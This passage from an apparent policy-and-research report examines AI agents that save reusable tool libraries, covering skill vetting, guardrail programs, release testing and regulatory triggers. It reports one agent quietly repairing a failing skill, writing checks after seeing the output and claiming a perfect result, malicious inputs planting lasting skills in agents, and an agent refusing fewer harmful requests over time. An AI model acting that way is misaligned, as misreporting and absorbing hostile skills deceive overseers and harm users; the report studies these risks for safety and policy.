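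Readable code is an advantage only if someone reads and understands it. The agents in Shao and colleagues' test accepted most of the malicious projects, even though those projects were readable.

### What checks have caught

Shang and colleagues tested four checks that a skill had to pass before the agent could use it: a format check, a trial on separate tasks, a review by a model, and a test of the skills together. The table shows results after five rounds on the same 50 tasks.

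| Checks | Success (%) | Skills in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 179 |
| All four | 72 | 37 |
| All except format | 70 | 37 |
| All except the trial | 62 | 45 |
| All except the model's review | 68 | 40 |
| All except the joint test | 64 | 58 |

The trial on separate tasks mattered most, which suggests that running a skill is more informative than reading it. The joint test was the second most important, so some skills that seemed harmless alone did harm together. However, the agent had learned its skills from these 50 tasks. On 25 unseen tasks, the checked library raised the success rate from 32% to 44%, or three more tasks.

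Lin and colleagues compared a scanner with a requirement for human approval. They gave OpenClaw and Hermes 40 malicious inputs, three times each, with GPT-5 as the model. By default, Hermes does not scan the executable skills it writes from its own interactions, and all 40 attacks left a lasting skill this way. Hermes does scan skills that it installs by another route, but the scanner blocked only one. OpenClaw held all 40 as proposals that needed the user's approval. This is good evidence for putting a check on every route into the library, but weaker evidence that approval works, because OpenClaw also holds harmless proposals and the experiment did not test whether users would recognize the dangerous ones.

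The agent that tests a tool should not be able to edit it. *AEVAL* (2026) describes a skill that failed because of a missing configuration entry. The agent testing it quietly repaired the skill, reran it and reported a perfect result, based on checks it had written after seeing the corrected output. A pass rate can also miss side effects. The method in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compares runs with and without a skill, and flags files or other targets that the agent changes only when it has the skill.

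Removing a harmful skill would be more effective if libraries recorded where each skill came from, because people could then find the skills derived from it. Shang and colleagues note that existing libraries do not record which skills an agent had in view when it wrote a new one.

### Guardrails that accumulate

A library can also store its own safeguards. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes programs to check an agent's planned actions. When EVOLVE identifies a risk that needs a check, it writes a Python program and merges it with a similar stored one if it finds one. It then runs the result in an isolated environment, and a separate auditing agent decides whether to add it to the library.

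Yang and colleagues compared EVOLVE with four other defenses on three benchmarks, using four models. They scored each defense by F1, which is high only if the defense catches most unsafe actions and raises few false alarms. EVOLVE scored highest in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model, with scores between 0.86 and 0.92. In a physical test, it stopped a robot arm from swinging a knife.

Accumulating tools contributed little to these scores. Removing the step that finds and merges stored programs lowered F1 on one benchmark from 0.91 to 0.89, while replacing the open-ended analysis of each case with a fixed list of risks lowered it to 0.64. As in VESTA, writing a tool for the case at hand seems to matter more than keeping old ones.

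On average, over 20% of the new guardrail programs had security vulnerabilities themselves, and the share reached 50% for GPT-4o on tasks involving connected devices. Auditing reduced the share from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek on programming tasks, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o on financial tasks. A language model counted the flaws, and both it and the auditor looked for ten common types, so more flaws may have remained than were counted. A flaw that survives the audit could do more harm in a guardrail than in an ordinary tool, because the system may rely on the guardrail to approve many later actions, much as SEAR's agent relied on its faulty success detector.

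## Testing and regulating systems that improve after release

An AI company usually tests a new model before release, in a harness it chose. Customers then put the model into other harnesses, where their agents keep saving tools. A year later, an agent may do things the tested system could not, although nobody has trained or released a new model. Most current and proposed rules are triggered by new models, large training runs or faster AI research, so an agent that improves only through its tool library would rarely trigger them.

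### How large the gains can be

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways of improving a model after its initial training. These included better prompts, tools, agent harnesses, methods of choosing among several answers, and further training on selected data. To compare them, the researchers estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

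CEG = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that matches the enhanced model without using the enhancement. If a new prompt improves the model as much as training it with five times the computation would, the prompt's CEG is 5.

Most of the enhancements had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. Any further training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Toolformer, for example, was a small model trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train.

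Learning to use tools changed Toolformer's weights, so its gain was not a fixed-weight improvement. An agent called LATS kept its weights fixed and had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 10 on a set of programming problems. But it used about 80 times as much computation per problem as the plain model, so much of its gain may have come from extra attempts. None of the estimates isolates the effect of tools that an agent wrote and kept.

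CEG is also undefined for many agents. A model without a harness cannot browse the web however much computation goes into its training, so there is no C′ to compare with. Where more training barely helps, the estimates become unreliable. One extrapolation gave a CEG of 1.2 million for a combination of further training and majority voting on competition mathematics, and Davidson and colleagues warn that some of these figures look implausibly high.

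They suggest comparing agents with other agents instead. One way to do this is to ask how much of the gap between two models a library closes. On SEAR's RoboLab tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% without a library and Claude Opus 5 scored 61.9%. With Opus 5's library, GPT-5.6-sol scored 60.6%, so the library closed

(60.6 − 46.9) / (61.9 − 46.9) ≈ 91%

of the gap. This is easier to interpret than a gain of 13.7 points, but it holds only for those robot tasks. A stronger model is usually better at many other things as well.

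In 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, showed that raising the usual caps on how much computation agents may use during a test changes their measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the frontier appears to move. Stored tools can have a similar effect, because an agent that saves steps gets further on the same budget. The two gains probably overlap, since an agent with a large budget can write the tools it lacks. A tight cap and an empty tool library could therefore both make a release test understate what the agent will do later.

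### Why a release test goes out of date

Companies do much of their safety training and testing before release, and the results remain relevant while the system stays the same. But if agents keep learning, one tested system becomes thousands of slightly different, untested ones. A survey by Gladstone, an AI consultancy, ranked continuous learning as the riskiest stage in an AI system's life and training as the least risky.

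A tool library is easier to oversee than a model that keeps changing its own weights, because people can read the new code and delete it. But an agent's behavior can still change while its weights stay fixed. The coding agent studied by Shao and colleagues refused far fewer harmful requests after it had saved strategies from ordinary work. Tests after release should therefore cover which requests an agent refuses as well as what it can do.

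Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models with the best enhancements available and treating the results as a lower bound on the models' capabilities. They also propose a safety buffer, in which a company takes precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a threshold met if the model passed half the tasks.

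It is hard to decide how large a buffer to leave for gains from tool libraries. Suppose a company wants to restrict any model that can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. If it expects libraries to add 12 points, the average gain in SEAR for models in the middle range, it should restrict models that score 38% or more at release. But the largest gain in SEAR was 46.6 points. A buffer that large would restrict any model that scored 3.4% or more, including many that would never become dangerous. Measuring each model's gain would be better than assuming one.

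### A test with three libraries

A better release test would give the same model the same tasks, harness and budget under three conditions:

- An empty library, as in an ordinary test.
- A library that the model has built over many earlier tasks.
- A library inherited from a stronger model.

SEAR's results for GPT-5.6-sol show why it is useful to test a model with an empty library, its own library and another model's library. GPT-5.6-sol scored lower with its own library than with an empty one, but much higher with Opus 5's. A tester who tried only the empty library would have missed that gain, and one who tried only the first two would have concluded that libraries make this model worse.

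The agent that starts each task with an empty library may write tools but should lose them when the task ends, and no test task should have been used to build any library. Testers should build several libraries for each condition, because a single one may be unusually good or bad. For safety, the best library matters more than the average one because other people can copy it, but testers should run it again on new tasks to check that its result wasn't luck.

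Building a library takes time. In SEAR, a library that had been through RoboLab drew on up to 417 hours of practice, or more than 17 days, because each task started with the tools saved from the last. A company could shorten the delay by starting from existing libraries or by stopping once further practice adds little. Yunjue Agent made most of its improvement in about the first thousand questions, though specialized work may take longer. If the tasks are dangerous, the finished library is too, and testers would have to keep it secure or have the agent practice on harmless substitutes.

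The inherited library may be the most realistic of the three conditions. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, says that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them. A new model can inherit the tools and notes its predecessor saved, so it may rarely work with an empty library.

Inheritance also means that a test can go out of date because of someone else's release. If a stronger model appears and its users publish their tools, older models may be able to do more than they could before. Testers would then have to repeat the third part of the test on models that have not changed.

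### What company policies respond to

A rule can be triggered by a new model, the computation used in training, a measured capability, or self-modification. The large AI companies' safety policies mainly use measured capabilities as triggers. For AI research, some also use the speed of progress.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

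This framework also covers agents that substantially advance the frontier, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. OpenAI might therefore have to reassess a model if it added a powerful tool library to its own product. It probably would not have to do so when a customer's agent builds a library, because OpenAI would not have changed anything.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. Another applies to models that could automate the work of any AI research team at Google at a similar cost. The company tries to test models with suitable harnesses, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build. A harness could include a tool library, but the framework does not require one.

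Anthropic's policy once had a trigger better suited to gradual improvement. The October 2024 version called for a full new assessment once six months' worth of further training and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. The six months were calendar time and passed whether or not there was a new model. Such an assessment could have examined a growing tool library along with other changes.

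Anthropic has since changed its approach. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this threshold concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On November 9, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

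Both statements can be true, because one concerns a model and the other the company's research as a whole. A company-wide threshold has the advantage of covering research tools that help to double the pace, whoever wrote them. But it doesn't cover anything customers' agents store, and METR's doubts about the company's early warning threshold suggest that it is difficult to apply in time.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's October roadmap, policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of AI development.

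### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The model's provider then has extra duties, including testing it and reducing its risks.

A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of a new one. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original, or more than 10^25 operations for a model trained with 3 × 10^25. Writing and saving tools involves no training, so it would not count toward this threshold, however many tools were saved. Most of the training-based enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed would also fall far below the threshold.

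Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if the model is below the computation threshold, and one factor the Commission may consider is "the tools it has access to". A voluntary code of practice also asks providers of the most capable models to update their risk reports when a model's abilities change materially, for example because it has access to additional tools. This part of the code comes closest to covering fixed-weight improvement, but it applies to the model's provider, who may never learn about a tool library on a customer's computer.

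Separate rules apply to complete AI systems in areas the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring. An unplanned change after release can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment. Changes the provider planned and assessed in advance do not count, even if the system keeps learning. A provider could describe in advance how its agent will write and check tools, but not every tool the agent will write.

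### Proposals in the United States

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI. Under the speed limits, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

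Only a new model triggers the waiting period, so an old model's tool library could grow without triggering it. The old model could also keep writing research tools during the wait, and the new model could use them as soon as it was allowed to work. The wait would still delay whatever the new model could contribute beyond those tools, which is probably the larger part on current evidence.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. Because liability does not depend on a new model, it could apply to a tool that leaks private data a year after release, though a court might have to divide the blame among the model's developer, the operator of the harness and the person who published the tool. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary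 but not enough, because companies' incentives are not aligned with safety.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. According to a November 2026 article in Reason magazine, it would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. A ban based on traits could in principle apply to an agent with fixed weights if its tool library gave it one of those traits.

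Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The effect of such a ban would depend on how it defined the term. If it covered any system that modifies itself, keeps the change and uses it in later work, it might prohibit the librarian's agent from saving a parser. If it covered only systems that have become better at improving themselves, no one has yet shown that an agent relying on executable tools alone would qualify. Prosecutors would also need something like the swap test to prove a violation, and even researchers with full access have struggled to get clear results from it.

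The table compares the triggers.

| Rule or proposal | Main trigger | Effect of a growing tool library |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Measured capability or a significant change in deployment | Possible review if OpenAI adds the library |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Measured capability and the pace of AI progress | None unless tests or research reveal a large gain |
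| Anthropic's research threshold (2026) | Pace of AI progress | Counts only if it helps to double the pace |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Mainly training computation | Possible update to the provider's risk report |
| Amodei's waiting period | A much stronger new model | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Traits of a system | Depends on whether the agent gains a listed trait |
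| Casar's narrower ban | Self-improvement | Depends on the definition |

### The evidence governments want

AISI's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, discusses what evidence would help governments and the public follow the automation of AI research. Like Anthropic, it uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a process that needs no human intervention. A tool library does not meet that definition while people still choose research priorities and judge results, as AISI finds they do now.

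AISI is concerned that AI progress could become too fast for people to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. It also points out that as AI does more of the research, each generation of AI shapes the next one more. Governments therefore need to know how quickly capabilities are growing, how much of the research AI is doing, and whether human oversight is keeping up.

Anthropic has proposed that companies publish three measurements: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computation. These would cover much of what AISI is worried about, but they would not separate the effect of stored tools from the effect of better models. To measure the effect of stored tools, a company could run its research agents on a fixed set of tasks every few months, with and without their current library.

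Computation records would be a poor substitute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work and disclose what share goes to improving AI capabilities. In the paper's example, a company that slows down cuts this share from 66% to 20% and uses 51% of its computation to serve customers. But an agent can save useful tools while it serves customers, and the log might record this only as customer work. Shifting computation from research to customers could even give agents more experience to store.

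Better data may not settle whether AI progress will speed up or level off. CSET considers the existing evidence insufficient and wants better indicators, but it warns that experts make different assumptions about how AI research works, so they could still disagree after seeing the same data. Governments also have limited power to demand the data. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge during development, before any release, but AISI offers to help companies agree on good practice without seeking to impose requirements.

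### Whether tool libraries need their own rules

One argument against separate rules is that most gains are small. SEAR's library added less than a point on average where a model already did well, and gains in most long experiments leveled off early. Libraries are also scattered across many private computers, and many of their tools are ordinary scripts. A law requiring people to register or license these libraries would cover a lot of harmless software and be almost impossible to enforce without inspecting people's computers.

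A vague rule could also do more harm than the tools. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, makes a similar point about slowing AI in general. It describes "pacing" as a term that could cover many different policies and warns against giving up economic growth and medical advances lightly, but it also treats the risks of automated AI research as serious.

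The opposing argument is that rules tied to new models miss improvements that almost anyone can make. Few organizations can afford to train a frontier model, but Davidson and colleagues point out that many more can enhance one. A single published library can reach every user of a model at once, and the average gain is little help in estimating how dangerous the best library could be. Developers who run a model on their own servers can monitor its use and block some dangerous applications, but they lose that ability once people can download the weights. A large gain discovered after that would be very hard to undo.

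These views conflict less than they seem to, because gains can be small on average while a few are large and dangerous. Requiring developers of the most capable models to run the three-library test before release would be a more practical way to find those few than licensing every library. Models that people can download would face the strictest version. Developers could repeat the test when a widely shared library substantially raises an older model's score on dangerous tasks. The trigger would then be a measured capability, and nobody would have to inspect the librarian's parser. The main weakness is that developers and governments would learn of private libraries only if someone reported them or used them to cause harm.
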